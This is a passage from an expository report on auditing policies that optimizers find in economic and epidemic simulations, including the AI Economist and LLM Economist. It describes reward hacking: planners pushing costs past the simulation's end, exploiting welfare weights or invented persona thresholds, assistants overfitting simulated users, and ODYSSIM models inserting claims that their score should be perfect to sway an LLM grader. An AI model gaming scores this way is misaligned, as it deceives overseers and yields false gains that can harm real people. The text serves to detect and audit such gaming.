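Consequences that occur after a simulation ends don't affect a policy's score unless the scoring accounts for them. Suppose a planner controls a government's budget for ten simulated years. In year ten it borrows 100 coins from abroad at 5% interest and gives them to households, which raises simulated welfare by 100. The debt of 105 coins is due in year eleven, after the simulation has ended, so the score leaves out the repayment.

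In a real economy, someone would have to repay the loan. If each coin of tax costs households 1.2 coins, because taxes also discourage work, repayment costs them 126 coins in year eleven. At a discount rate of 5%, that is worth 120 coins in year ten. The loan therefore makes households worse off by 20 coins, while the simulator records a gain of 100.

An auditor can lengthen the horizon in two ways. The first is to freeze the ten-year policy and run the economy for another ten years, with all debts still owed, to reveal the loss. The second is to optimize again over twenty years. If the planner now borrows in year twenty, the loan is an artifact of the stopping point.

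Comparing the two optimized runs also helps separate a lasting gain from a one-time gain at the end. Suppose a reform really adds 3 coins a year and the loan adds 100 at the end. Ignoring discounting, the total simulated gain is 130 coins over ten years and 160 over twenty. The extra ten years added 30 coins, so the lasting gain is 3 a year, whereas dividing the ten-year total by ten would give 13.

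Besides borrowing, a planner could push problems past the end of the simulation by letting roads decay or, in an epidemic, by keeping strict rules in force until the last day, which leaves the population still susceptible. The general fix is to subtract a penalty from the final score for everything left over, such as debts, repairs and expected infections. Stopping at a random date makes it harder to time a windfall, but if unpaid debts still aren't counted, the planner gains by borrowing at every opportunity.

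This planner is a constructed example. The documented case involves agents instead. Rawat describes households that spend down their wealth as the end of the simulation approaches. In the AI Economist, the planner cannot borrow, because it pays out exactly what it collects. Zheng and colleagues do not report any exploitation of the final year, but their runs end after 1,000 steps, and unsold wood and stone then count for nothing. A quick check would be to leave the last year or two out of the score and see whether the planner's gain changes.

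### Programs that score the same outcome in different ways

A policy search often uses separate pieces of code to find promising policies, pick a winner and calculate a confidence interval. If different people wrote them, they may define "welfare" differently. For example, suppose policy A produces welfare of 10 in each of four years, while policy B produces 4, 6, 8 and 14. A has the higher average (10 against 8), but B has the higher final value (14 against 10). An optimizer that maximizes the final value will favour B, even if the published table reports averages.

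Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026), in *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, name this problem and give evidence that it occurs in practice. They inspected the code of EpidemiOptim, a published toolbox for designing epidemic restrictions. It searches for policies using average costs over 30 random runs, re-evaluates the best ones with the randomness in their decisions switched off, and then picks a winner by adding up rescaled costs. Zhang and colleagues built a small epidemic model with the same structure and ran the search 500 times. The first and last scoring methods produced different winners in 64.2% of the searches.

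That figure overstates the practical difference. In both cases the winning policies suppressed the epidemic at nearly the maximum strength, and when they disagreed, the infection level that triggered restrictions differed by 0.44 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues consider this a material difference in timing, but they do not report how many more infections it would cause. EpidemiOptim's optimizer also looks for a set of good compromises between several objectives rather than a single best policy, so choosing one requires a further rule.

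The effect was stronger in an ecological model that Zhang and colleagues built to be vulnerable, in which welfare rises and falls over time. Inconsistent scoring changed the winning policy in 83% of 300 searches, and the policies it selected led to lower welfare and more inequality. The researchers warn that this rate reflects the model's design and is not universal.

Null results help show when the choice of measure matters. In a simulated enterprise, final and average welfare ranked the policies almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991, and switching between them never changed the winner in 300 searches. In another test, switching between mean and median had no significant effect. If outcomes rise or fall steadily, most measures rank the policies the same way. When the rankings differ, running more simulations hardly helps, because the stages measure different things.

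Zhang and colleagues also reanalysed published policies for a lake that can suddenly turn murky if a town releases too much phosphorus into it. The policy selected under the published rule met targets for both economic benefit and water quality in 40.1% of 1,000 scenarios. When they applied a rule based on meeting both targets to the same candidates, the selected policy succeeded in 55.2%. This improvement is unsurprising because the second rule selects for that measure. The second policy was also riskier for the lake, with a reliability of 0.90 rather than 1.00. The comparison shows that the choice of scoring rule can change which policy is selected, but it does not show that the published rule was a mistake.

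The remedy is to write one scoring function and have every stage call it. In Zhang and colleagues' epidemic model, this made the stages' scores agree in all 100 checks and added about 3% to the running time. An auditor can test an existing program by saving one set of simulated histories, passing it to each stage and comparing the scores. A shared function guarantees only that the scores are consistent, and any mistake in the function will affect every stage.

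A paper's text and formulas can also be inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues describe their utilitarian objective as weighting each agent by the inverse of its pre-tax income, but the formula in their methods section uses the inverse of the agent's stock of coins. An agent with large savings and a low current income would get a high weight if the objective used income and a low weight if it used coins. Anyone reusing the objective should check which version the code contains.

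### Welfare weights that reward lower earnings

Dividing by income causes a more serious problem. *LLM Economist* calculates welfare as

W = Σ u_i / z_i

where u_i is a worker's utility and z_i is that worker's pre-tax income. The division is meant to give poor people more weight. But income depends on how much people work, so a tax can raise a worker's weight by making that worker poorer.

The following is an analysis of the formula, not an exploit that anyone has reported. Suppose many identical workers each have the utility

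u = 2(√c − 1) − 0.1z

where c is income after tax and rebate, and the last term is the burden of earning z. This is a simple case of the utility function in *LLM Economist*. The government levies a flat tax and returns the revenue in equal shares, so every worker ends up with c = z. But each still works less, because almost all the tax on an extra hour goes to others. At tax rate t, each chooses an income of 100(1 − t)².

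| Tax rate | Income | Utility | Score per worker (utility ÷ income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 8.0 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 64 | 7.6 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 25 | 5.5 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.6 | 0.40 |

The planner would choose the 80% tax, which gives the highest possible score. Everyone's income falls by 96% and everyone's utility by 80%, yet simulated welfare is five times as high. This economy has no poor people to help, so the entire gain comes from the weights.

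Zheng and colleagues rescale their weights to add up to 1, which solves the problem for identical workers but not for unequal ones. Suppose a rich worker earns 100 and has a utility of 8, while a poor worker earns 25 and has a utility of 3. The rescaled weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the welfare score is 4.0. If the rich worker cuts back to an income of 64, their utility falls to 7.6 and the poor worker's stays at 3. But the rich worker's weight rises to 0.28, so the welfare score increases to 4.3 even though one worker is worse off and neither is better off.

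*LLM Economist* reports that the share of workers in each pre-tax income bracket stayed stable, so there is no sign that its planner reduced earnings on a large scale. But its workers may choose to work zero hours, which would make the formula divide by zero unless the code prevents it. A worker with very low but nonzero earnings could also dominate the total.

To test for this, the auditor should recompute the gain with each person's weight fixed at its value under the status quo policy. With fixed weights, the score in the table would fall from 0.08 to 0.016 as the tax rises to 80%. The auditor should also list the change in utility for each group of agents. If the score rises even though no group gains, the measure is faulty.

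### Rounding, limits and the length of a step

Small numerical choices can decide a close ranking. The AI Economist sets tax rates in steps of five percentage points, while the Saez tax it is compared with can take any value. This rounding puts its planner at a slight disadvantage, so it cannot explain the planner's lead. In *LLM Economist*, the planner can change each rate by at most 20 points per tax year, so going from 10% to 90% takes at least four years. A short run could end before the planner reaches the rate it is moving toward.

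Limits inside the economy can matter more. Zheng and colleagues cap the skill of their best builders, but the best tax on top incomes depends on how many people earn far more than the rest. Raising the cap would show whether it affects the planner's top rate. In Chen and Zhang's model, the formula for the chance of filling a vacancy gives an impossible probability of 1.9 at a tightness of 0.1. Unless the code caps the probability at 1, the learned behaviour lies where the formula is invalid. A program can catch such errors by checking at every step that probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and that money and goods add up.

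The effect of a per-step rate depends on how much time each step represents. Zheng and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.998 per step. A tax year has 100 steps, so the factor compounds to 0.82 a year, equivalent to an interest rate of about 22%. When the planner sets the first year's taxes, a gain 900 steps later counts for about a sixth as much as an immediate one. To test for such effects, an auditor can halve the step length, convert all rates to match and retrain the agents. If the new policy no longer beats the status quo, the original policy's advantage depended on the step length.

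## Checking policies tuned against language-model citizens

When a language model plays a taxpayer, a program sends it a prompt at each step containing a description of a person, the current tax rates, the person's recent income and a question about how many hours the person will work. The program extracts a number from the reply and passes it to the simulated economy. The taxpayer's response to a tax therefore depends on the model's training, the wording of the prompt and the code that extracts the number, and a planner can exploit quirks in any of them.

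### Quirks that can raise a score

Developers train chat models to be helpful, which also tends to make them agreeable, so a simulated citizen may accept a tax that a real one would resent or avoid. Because simulated respondents also vary too little, as noted earlier, a policy that happens to suit one simulated citizen can suit dozens.

The prompt can also steer the answers. In *LLM Economist*, when working less has reduced a worker's utility, the worker's prompt can include advice that the hours are too low and need to rise. The hours chosen may then reflect this advice more than the person described in the prompt. The planner's prompt included instructions to try varied taxes and to settle on the best one found. The planner reached 84.9% of the best attainable welfare with both instructions, 77.9% without the first, and 63.0% without the second.

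The code that reads the replies can also add errors. Suppose a high tax leads workers to cut their week from 40 hours to 30, but a fifth of the replies are unreadable and the code assumes 40 hours for those. Average hours come out at 32, so the simulator overstates earnings by about 7%. If a complicated tax led to more unreadable replies, the workers would look less sensitive to taxes than they are. *LLM Economist* has a default of 40 hours but does not explain what its code does with an unreadable reply.

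### The satisfaction penalty in *LLM Economist*

In the main experiments in *LLM Economist*, the open model Llama 3.1 8B plays all 100 workers and the planner. Each worker has a fixed skill, drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data, and a short biography written by a language model. The biographies draw on population statistics for each trait separately, so they only approximate how traits such as age and occupation are related. Workers choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The planner receives the distribution of incomes and utilities, along with the best tax schedule so far, and adjusts seven tax rates once per tax year. As the earlier audit of learning speed showed, the planner does much worse when tax years are too short for the workers to adapt.

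In the version with seven brackets, a worker's utility is

u = (value of income after tax) − (burden of work) − (1 − s) · φ

where s is 1 if the model declares the worker satisfied with the tax and 0 if not. The penalty φ is large. Language models chose it so that a mismatch of one tax bracket would halve a worker's utility.

The planner's tax schedule raised simulated welfare 93% above its level under the 2024 US federal schedule. A grid search, which tried small changes to the tax rates and kept the best, raised it 114%. Both figures come from the same kind of simulated worker, so the difference shows that the grid search was better at finding high-scoring schedules in the simulation, but not that its schedule would be better for people.

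The planner flattened the lowest four brackets and cut the top rate by 5 points, which are fairly modest changes for a near-doubling of welfare. The dissatisfaction penalty could account for much of the gain. Suppose all workers have the same utility when satisfied and half as much when dissatisfied. If a new tax reduces the dissatisfied share from 80% to 20%, average utility rises by 50%, even if nobody's income or hours change. If everyone goes from dissatisfied to satisfied, average utility doubles.

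*LLM Economist* does not split the 93% into satisfaction and other causes, but it plots the utility of one representative worker. Early on, dissatisfaction lowered this worker's utility by about 30,000 units, and by the last tax year the penalty had almost disappeared. The inverse-income weights discussed earlier would magnify the effect among the poor. Because φ is the same for everyone, satisfying a worker who earns $20,000 adds nine times as much to welfare as satisfying one who earns $180,000.

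Real people resent taxes they consider unfair, so a welfare measure can reasonably include satisfaction. But here language models determine both who is satisfied and how much that satisfaction counts toward welfare.

### A persona that sets its own thresholds

One of the personas is a 32-year-old technology entrepreneur to whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". In a published example of the model's reasoning, the entrepreneur earns about $180,000 and is in the 32% bracket. By the model's calculation, the entrepreneur keeps 68% of the next dollar, above a target of 65%, and pays about 22% of total income in tax, below a limit of 25%. The model's output still describes government spending as inefficient, but it classifies the entrepreneur as satisfied.

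Neither the 65% nor the 25% appears in the published description of the entrepreneur, so the model probably made them up. A planner could exploit them by raising the entrepreneur's marginal rate from 32% to 35%, and the total tax bill by almost $5,400 a year, without triggering the penalty. At 36%, the penalty would apply and cut the entrepreneur's utility in half, though a real entrepreneur would hardly notice the difference between 35% and 36%.

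The planner would not need access to this reasoning, because welfare would drop whenever it tried 36%. The size of the drop depends on how many workers share the threshold. If every worker has a different one, welfare falls gradually as the tax rises. If the model gives 30 of the 100 workers the same 65% target, and all have equal utility and weight, one extra percentage point of tax cuts welfare by 15%. A planner would then stop at exactly 35% because of a threshold that exists only in the model's replies.

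*LLM Economist* reports no such exploit, and the model may invent different thresholds each time it answers. The paper also includes no test of its taxes, or of its workers' reactions to them, on people. The danger is inferred from one example and the size of the penalty. Stronger evidence comes from a related field, where developers train assistants by having them talk to simulated users.

### Assistants that learned to suit a simulated user

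In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to handle customer requests, such as changing an order, by updating a database. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. The reward depended on how close the database came to the correct final state, so an assistant could not earn it by flattering the customer. The assistant could still learn how to get helpful replies from this particular simulated customer.

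To test for this, the researchers trained two versions of an assistant. One practiced with a simulated customer set to a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose nearly the same words each time. The other's customer was set to 1.0, which makes replies more varied. The assistant with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher rewards. Its score on retail tasks stayed high with that customer, but when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The assistant trained on varied replies earned less in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 did not fall this way and eventually passed the other assistant's.

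The rise and fall resembles the overoptimization curves for reward models, except that the error is in the simulated person rather than the score. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the assistant learned phrasings that got DeepSeek to give extra hints. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how either assistant would perform with people.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used real people to test assistants trained with simulated users. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, keeping the training method and the language models that graded the conversations the same. One simulated user was a chat model told to role-play a person. Another was the same model after further training (fine-tuning) on what real users had typed to chatbots. In a later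 study, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

The table gives each assistant's gain over the untrained one. The first four rows are in points on a 100-point scale, graded by language models. The last row shows how often people preferred the trained assistant, with 50% meaning no preference.

| Who played the user in the test | Trained with role-playing model | Trained with fine-tuned model |
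|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | +20.0 | +20.2 |
| Role-playing model with varied personalities | +16.7 | +21.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | +12.0 | +21.6 |
| Second model, fine-tuned on other conversations | +11.9 | +21.7 |
| People | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing model produced a gain of 20 points in simulation and no measurable gain with people. Switching to other simulated users revealed only part of the problem, because even the least favourable one showed a gain of about 12 points. Some of that remainder may come from the language models that did the grading, but they graded both assistants, so their grading does not explain why people preferred one to the other. The role-play training did have some benefit. Suh and colleagues found that, on a benchmark of real user requests, the assistant trained this way beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time.

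Training with a bad simulated user can make an assistant worse. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an assistant helped a simulated user revise a document and was rewarded for how closely the result matched a target text. Training with an ordinary prompted model as the user lowered the score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with a fine-tuned model raised it to 34.6. The researchers attribute the drop to the prompted model's tendency to accept wrong edits. On mathematics problems, however, training with the prompted model raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%. Although the researchers describe the fine-tuned simulator as aligned with human behaviour, it was trained on conversations generated by a larger language model. The results therefore show that the choice of simulated user matters, but not that human data caused the improvement.

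### How closely models imitate people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users differ from people. They had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. Both groups dealt with the same customer-service assistant.

The simulated customers were politer and more forthcoming than real ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. A model built to imitate users gave 4.8 identifying details per message, such as order numbers, while people gave 2.6. Most general-purpose models made the assistant's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulated customer.

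Models also rate experiences more generously than people do, which matters when a simulator relies on their satisfaction ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness far higher than people did and reported more willingness to use it again, although it was slightly stricter in judging whether the task had succeeded.

Changing the prompt did not easily fix these faults. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index, and its match with human success rates worsened. The trial covered only 50 tasks, and other prompts may do better.

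For opinions and choices, which are closer to what a policy simulator needs, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions. The models had to predict what share of a group chose each option. The score is roughly

100 · (1 − distance between prediction and people / distance between uniform guess and people)

where a uniform guess gives every option the same share. Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B. A uniform guess is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 82% and 18% is off by 12 points and scores 40.

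The best of 45 models scored 40.8, most scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. Scores generally rose with model size. The largest Llama 3.1, about fifty times the size of the version that plays the workers in *LLM Economist*, scored 28.4. The training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant raised scores on questions where people mostly agree and lowered them where people are divided, as they often are on taxes. Hu and colleagues also asked single questions with no history, so a good score would not show that a model can play a worker through years of changing taxes.

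Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, tested models on a newer benchmark of 23 tasks, including conversation, role-play and predicting survey answers. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all averaged about 65 out of 100, though these scores are not comparable with SIMBENCH's. The researchers' own model, which has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 21.4 million recorded interactions, averaged 64.6. When it played the airline and shop customers, its reactions to the assistant were almost as close to people's as different groups of people's were to one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the least human-like customers. A newer or more capable model therefore does not necessarily simulate citizens better, and training on records of human behaviour may help more.

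### From conversations to taxes

A tax planner has fewer ways to exploit a simulated person than an assistant does. An assistant can choose any words at every turn, while the planner in *LLM Economist* sets seven numbers. The planner also searches much less. With the batch sizes of LOGIGEN's main experiment, the assistant would have had about 300,000 conversations before its retail score began to fall. The planner tries fewer than 50 schedules in a run, which is enough to find a threshold at 35% but probably not an exploit that requires a precise combination of rates.

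In the version of *LLM Economist* where workers vote on who sets the tax, each candidate writes a platform to win their votes. Candidates can choose their words as freely as an assistant can, and agreeable voters may favor a persuasive platform over a good tax.

The habits of simulated customers may not matter for taxes, because a polite simulated worker can still respond realistically to a marginal tax rate. A bigger worry is that agreeable models may report income honestly and keep working hard when real people would not. The dialogue studies did not measure this.

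Simulated people are also harder to fix for taxes than for dialogue. Suh and colleagues could fine-tune on a huge collection of real chats and have people try the result within an hour or so. Records of how people adjusted to past taxes are scarcer and cover a narrower range, and people take years to adjust. The dialogue experiments are therefore good evidence that optimizing against a role-playing model can produce a false gain, but a government can't use them to estimate how much of a 93% gain would be false.

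### Changing the citizens under a frozen policy

An auditor can test whether a gain depends on a model's quirks by freezing the policy and changing one feature of the citizens at a time. After each change, the citizens need a full tax year to adapt, and the auditor has to rescore the status quo policy too. These checks take little compute. *LLM Economist* ran 100 workers on eight graphics processors at one step every four seconds, so a tax year of 128 steps takes about nine minutes. Scoring two policies with ten prompts at three temperatures would take about eight and a half hours.

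The auditor should rerun the simulation with prompts that give the same facts in different words. For example, a worker might be told in one version that they keep 68 cents of the next dollar, and in another that they pay 32 cents of it in tax. The auditor should also reword the biographies and try removing hints about whether to work more. If the gain is 90% with the original wording and between 10% and 90% with the others, the planner has probably tuned the tax to the original wording. The auditor should also include the spread in gains across wordings in the estimate of model error used to shrink a simulated gain.

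A model may react to words such as "reform" or "progressive" instead of the tax rates. The auditor can remove this influence by calling the two schedules A and B and swapping the letters halfway through the runs. To measure the influence, the auditor can run a placebo test, scoring the status quo policy once under its own name and once as the reform. The rates are identical, so any consistent difference comes from the label.

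If a planner or candidate writes text for the citizens, the auditor should also rerun the simulation with the rates alone, because optimized text can include claims aimed at the scoring. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou and colleagues trained models to hold social conversations that another language model graded. Some learned to insert claims that their relationship score should be perfect. A detector found such tricks in 20% to 25% of cases, and penalizing them brought that share close to zero.

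Rescoring a policy at several temperatures shows whether its gain depends on predictable citizens. The LOGIGEN result suggests also using a high temperature during the search, so that the planner is less able to fit one pattern of replies. However, temperature is a poor substitute for real variety, because it makes the same persona answer differently between runs without giving the population the range of circumstances and convictions that people have.

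*LLM Economist* reached 98.2% of the maximum welfare with GPT-4o as the base model, compared with 90.0% with Llama. These results measure how well each model searches for a high score. An auditor needs to know whether the tax found with Llama would keep its gain if GPT-4o played the workers, and these results don't show that.

The choice of the second model matters. In Suh and colleagues' table, adding varied personalities to the role-playing model reduced the false gain much less than switching to a model fine-tuned on real users. For a tax, the most informative second model would be one fine-tuned on records of how people responded to earlier tax changes. Two ordinary chat models may agree because their developers trained them on similar text to be similarly helpful. Zhou and colleagues, who studied simulated customers, warn that agreement between simulators cannot replace a check with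 people. Swapping the model also leaves the simulated economy, the welfare formula and the rest of the code unchanged, so it is a weaker test than running the policy in a separately built simulator.

*LLM Economist* logs what its agents do, and an auditor can search the stated reasons in such logs for round numbers, facts missing from the biography and mistakes in arithmetic. The entrepreneur may have made a mistake by placing a taxable income of $180,000 in the 32% bracket, since the 2024 US rates for a single person put it in the 24% bracket. The model may have misread the tax, or the entrepreneur may have faced one of the planner's own schedules, which the example doesn't specify. The auditor should also count unreadable replies under each policy, since a difference between policies could create a gain by itself.

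A model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer, so the auditor should test it. For the entrepreneur, the auditor can request a verdict many times at marginal rates of 34%, 35% and 36%, holding the total tax bill constant. If satisfaction drops sharply between 35% and 36%, the threshold exists in the simulation, and a planner's choice of 35% is suspect. Setting φ to zero and rescoring both policies shows how much of the gain depends on such verdicts.

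## Tracing a simulated gain to the assumptions behind it

Setting the satisfaction penalty in *LLM Economist* to zero would test one assumption about the simulated workers. A tax simulator relies on many others, such as how much people dislike work, what they know about future taxes and whether they can hide income. An auditor can find out which assumptions a gain depends on by replacing them with credible alternatives and rerunning the simulation.

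### Rescoring and re-optimizing

Changing an assumption may eliminate the chosen policy's gain or lead the planner to choose a different policy. The auditor can check the gain by rescoring, which means freezing the policy, retraining the agents under the new assumption and scoring the policy again alongside the status quo policy. Finding out whether the planner would choose a different policy requires re-optimizing, which means repeating the planner's whole search under the new assumption.

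In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained the AI Economist's planner on agents with an η of 0.23, where η sets how fast the value of an extra coin falls as an agent gets richer. They then tested the resulting tax on agents that had learned with other values of η, and trained new planners for those values. The table gives equality times productivity.

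| Tax | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.23 | η = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 527 | 427 | 326 | 162 |
| US-style tax | 637 | 497 | 335 | 150 |
| Saez tax | 597 | 487 | 381 | 189 |
| Planner trained at 0.23 | 628 | 515 | 386 | 123 |
| Planner re-optimized for the column's η | 683 | 543 | – | 137 |

On the agents it was trained with, the planner's tax beat the Saez tax by 5 points. When η rose to 0.27, it fell 66 points behind and did worse than no tax. Economists' estimates of how real people value extra income aren't precise enough to rule out an error that large in η. Zhao and colleagues also made the agents behave more randomly. Every tax then scored much lower, but the planner's stayed within 3 points of the best standard tax. How the planner's tax compares with standard taxes therefore depends much more on η than on how consistently the agents behave.

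Re-optimizing helped at 0.11 and 0.19, where the new planners beat every standard tax by 46 points. At 0.27, the new planner scored only 137. The Saez tax scored 189, and the planner could have set similar rates, so the search must have missed a better policy. Because a poor score after re-optimization can come from a weak search, the auditor should always score some standard policies for comparison.

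When Trott and colleagues varied the effects of restrictions, they rescored their existing pandemic policies without optimizing new ones. The policies usually kept their advantage, but the test doesn't show which policies the planner would have chosen under the other effects.

### A procedure for the audit

1. List the assumptions, including everything the agents cannot do.
2. Choose a credible alternative to each one. For hidden income, this could be the share that tax inspectors find in random audits.
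3. Change one assumption at a time and rescore the new and status quo policies on the same random seeds.
4. Re-optimize, starting with the assumptions that changed the gain most, and check whether the new policy beats the old one by more than the variation between seeds.
5. Change assumptions together to look for interactions. In the labour-market model, for example, neither correction worked alone.

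Setting a feature to zero is often a poor alternative. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (Kwon, Lee and Pouliot, 2024) discusses a study of several factors that distort investment. To measure how much each factor contributes, the study set all the others to zero. One of them was firms' uncertainty about their future productivity, which has to be above zero for the model to make sense.

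An alternative assumption should also fit the data about as well as the original. The AI Economist tuned skills and labour costs to produce a roughly realistic income distribution with η set at 0.23. In the table above, the score with no tax halves when η rises from 0.23 to 0.27, which suggests that nobody retuned the rest of the economy. Some of the planner's loss may therefore come from an economy that no longer resembles the intended one. A fairer test would retune skills and labour costs for each η before rescoring.

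### Dividing a gain between two assumptions

Suppose a planner proposes a tax on investment income with a simulated gain of 12 points. The simulator assumes that taxpayers cannot hide income (A) and cannot move savings abroad (B). The auditor rescores the tax under all four combinations of keeping each assumption or replacing it with a realistic amount of hiding or moving.

| | B in place | B replaced |
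|---|---|---|
| A in place | 12 | 4 |
| A replaced | 7 | 1 |

Starting from the original simulator, replacing A lowers the simulated gain by 5 points and replacing B lowers it by 8. Replacing both lowers it by 11, less than the sum of 13. If the auditor starts with neither assumption and adds one, A contributes 3 points and B contributes 6, for a total of 9. The totals differ because the assumptions interact. Once people have moved savings abroad, they have less income left at home to hide, so A matters less.

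The auditor could also replace one assumption after the other. The losses would then add up to 11, but each assumption's part would depend on the order. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in banks' forecasts and recommends averaging over all possible orders. The result is called the Shapley value, after a method for dividing the winnings of a group among its members:

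- share of A = ½ · [(4 − 1) + (12 − 7)] = 4
- share of B = ½ · [(7 − 1) + (12 − 4)] = 7

The remaining point is the gain left after the auditor replaces both assumptions. It may still depend on other assumptions that the auditor did not change.

Kwon and colleagues set out four conditions, and Shapley values are the only shares that meet all of them. The shares add up to the total change. An assumption that never affects the gain gets zero, and two that always have the same effect get equal shares. If the score is a sum of two parts, such as health and income, each assumption's share is the sum of its shares in the parts.

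The size of a change in an assumption is a poor guide to its share of the resulting difference. Kwon and colleagues compared how unevenly firms' returns on capital are spread in China and the United States, and divided the difference among their model's assumptions. From the US to the Chinese settings, the cost of adjusting investment fell to about a tenth of its US value, while the persistence of productivity fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. Each change had a share of about −13%, so each reduced the difference.

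A large share does not show that an assumption is false. If employers and banks report all income to the tax office, people may really be unable to hide it, and A's 4 points would be a real gain. The shares also depend on the alternatives, since assuming more tax evasion would make A's share larger. To judge the policy, the auditor needs evidence about how likely each assumption is to hold. If A has a 90% chance of being right, B has a 50% chance and the two are independent, the expected gain is

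0.45 · 12 + 0.45 · 4 + 0.05 · 7 + 0.05 · 1 = 7.6

This treats each alternative as correct whenever the original assumption is wrong.

### Related assumptions and the number of runs

Some combinations of assumptions are unlikely. A country that shares bank records with its neighbours makes it harder both to hide income and to move savings abroad, so one assumption would rarely hold without the other. The Shapley calculation still gives full weight to the cases where only one holds. The auditor can avoid this by grouping related assumptions and changing them together. In the example, the group's share is 11 points, and the auditor needs only two of the four runs.

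Grouping also saves computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each assumption, reaching 256 with eight. Rescoring them means retraining the agents 256 times, and re-optimizing also means repeating the planner's search each time. Using ten random seeds for every combination would take 2,560 training runs, and one AI Economist run takes a billion steps.

Faster software will make larger audits practical. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) presents a simulator that cuts the training time for learning agents in one family of macroeconomic models from hours to seconds. Running 256 combinations on one machine would take over three months at ten hours each, but 43 minutes at ten seconds each.

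The auditor can also skip some runs and calculate limits on the shares. Kwon and colleagues did this for a study of trade reform in Colombia that changed firing costs, tariffs and other trade costs but reported only six of the eight combinations. Together, the changes raised exports' share of revenue to 2.5 times its original level. Kwon and colleagues assumed, among other things, that removing two barriers would raise exports at least as much as removing either one. Under these assumptions, lower trade costs accounted for at least 0.98 out of the total increase of 1.5, whatever the results of the missing runs.

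### The AI Economist's irregular tax schedule

In the four-agent economy, the AI Economist set its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the neighbouring incomes, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. By contrast, the rates of the standard taxes either rise or fall with income.

The tax schedule also changed with the map. Zheng and colleagues tested ten agents on a map that water splits into two halves, only one of which has both wood and stone. When the planner's objective was equality times productivity, its rates depended on which agents started in the richer half. Incomes between 204 and 510 coins faced lower rates than incomes below 84 if the two most skilled builders started there, and higher rates if those builders started in the other half.

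Zheng and colleagues write that the economy is too complex to explain these schedules intuitively. They interpret the differences as evidence that the planner adapts to its surroundings. This is plausible, because a tax should depend on who can reach the resources they need.

But the planner may instead have fitted each tax to details of a tiny simulated world. Every run uses the same set of skills. With four agents, the bracket from 204 to 510 coins directly affects only the most skilled builder, so its rate works almost like a personal tax. Under the planner's tax, at least 64% more incomes fell in this bracket than under the other taxes, and 92% fewer fell in the top bracket. A real tax bracket contains many kinds of people, so a government could not set a rate for just one of them.

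Random variation in training doesn't explain the irregular rates. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of learned tax schedules and found a median of 0.15 within a setting and 0.57 between settings that differed in map, number of agents or objective. However, a planner would produce similar taxes in the same setting and different taxes elsewhere whether it was adapting to economic conditions or exploiting details of the map.

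To separate the explanations, an experimenter could create new maps that differ only in details that shouldn't matter to a real tax. These details are the positions of water and resources, the starting cells and each agent's exact skill. They would vary without changing the amount of wood and stone, the spread of skills or each skill group's access to resources. The experimenter would rescore the original tax on each map, then re-optimize it.

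If the planner had adapted to economic conditions, the tax would keep its gain and the new schedules would differ by about 0.15, as they do between seeds. If it had instead fitted the details, the gain would shrink and the schedules would differ much more. The six published scenarios can't be used for this comparison because they also differ in the number of agents or in who has access to resources.

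### Two values for the same elasticity

As mentioned earlier, regression put the elasticity in the Saez formula at about 0.87, but a value near 3 gave the highest welfare. An elasticity of e means that income falls by about e% when the share people keep after tax falls by 1%. For the regression, Zheng and colleagues trained agents under various flat taxes and fitted the line

log(total income) = e · log(1 − tax rate) + constant

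They found the value near 3 by trying a range of elasticities in the Saez formula, with three random seeds for each.

The difference has a large effect on the tax. In the top bracket, the formula is

top rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a · e)

where G is the weight that the welfare measure gives to top earners, and a is larger when few people earn far above the bracket's threshold. With illustrative values of G = 0 and a = 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a top rate of 36%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 14%.

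Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade, through which a tax on the best builder also lowers the poorer agents' income. The Saez formula leaves out this loss, but an elasticity near 3 partly compensates by keeping top rates low. This value therefore corrects the formula and doesn't mean that agents respond more than three times as strongly as the regression found.

The simulations support this mechanism, because prices and the sellers' incomes fell as the rate on the builder rose, but they don't show how much of the gap it explains. The formula also assumes a single period, while these agents can shift income between years. The one-step economy, where the planner and the Saez tax agree, can't separate these two explanations because it lacks both trade and the passage of time, and it also differs in having 100 agents.

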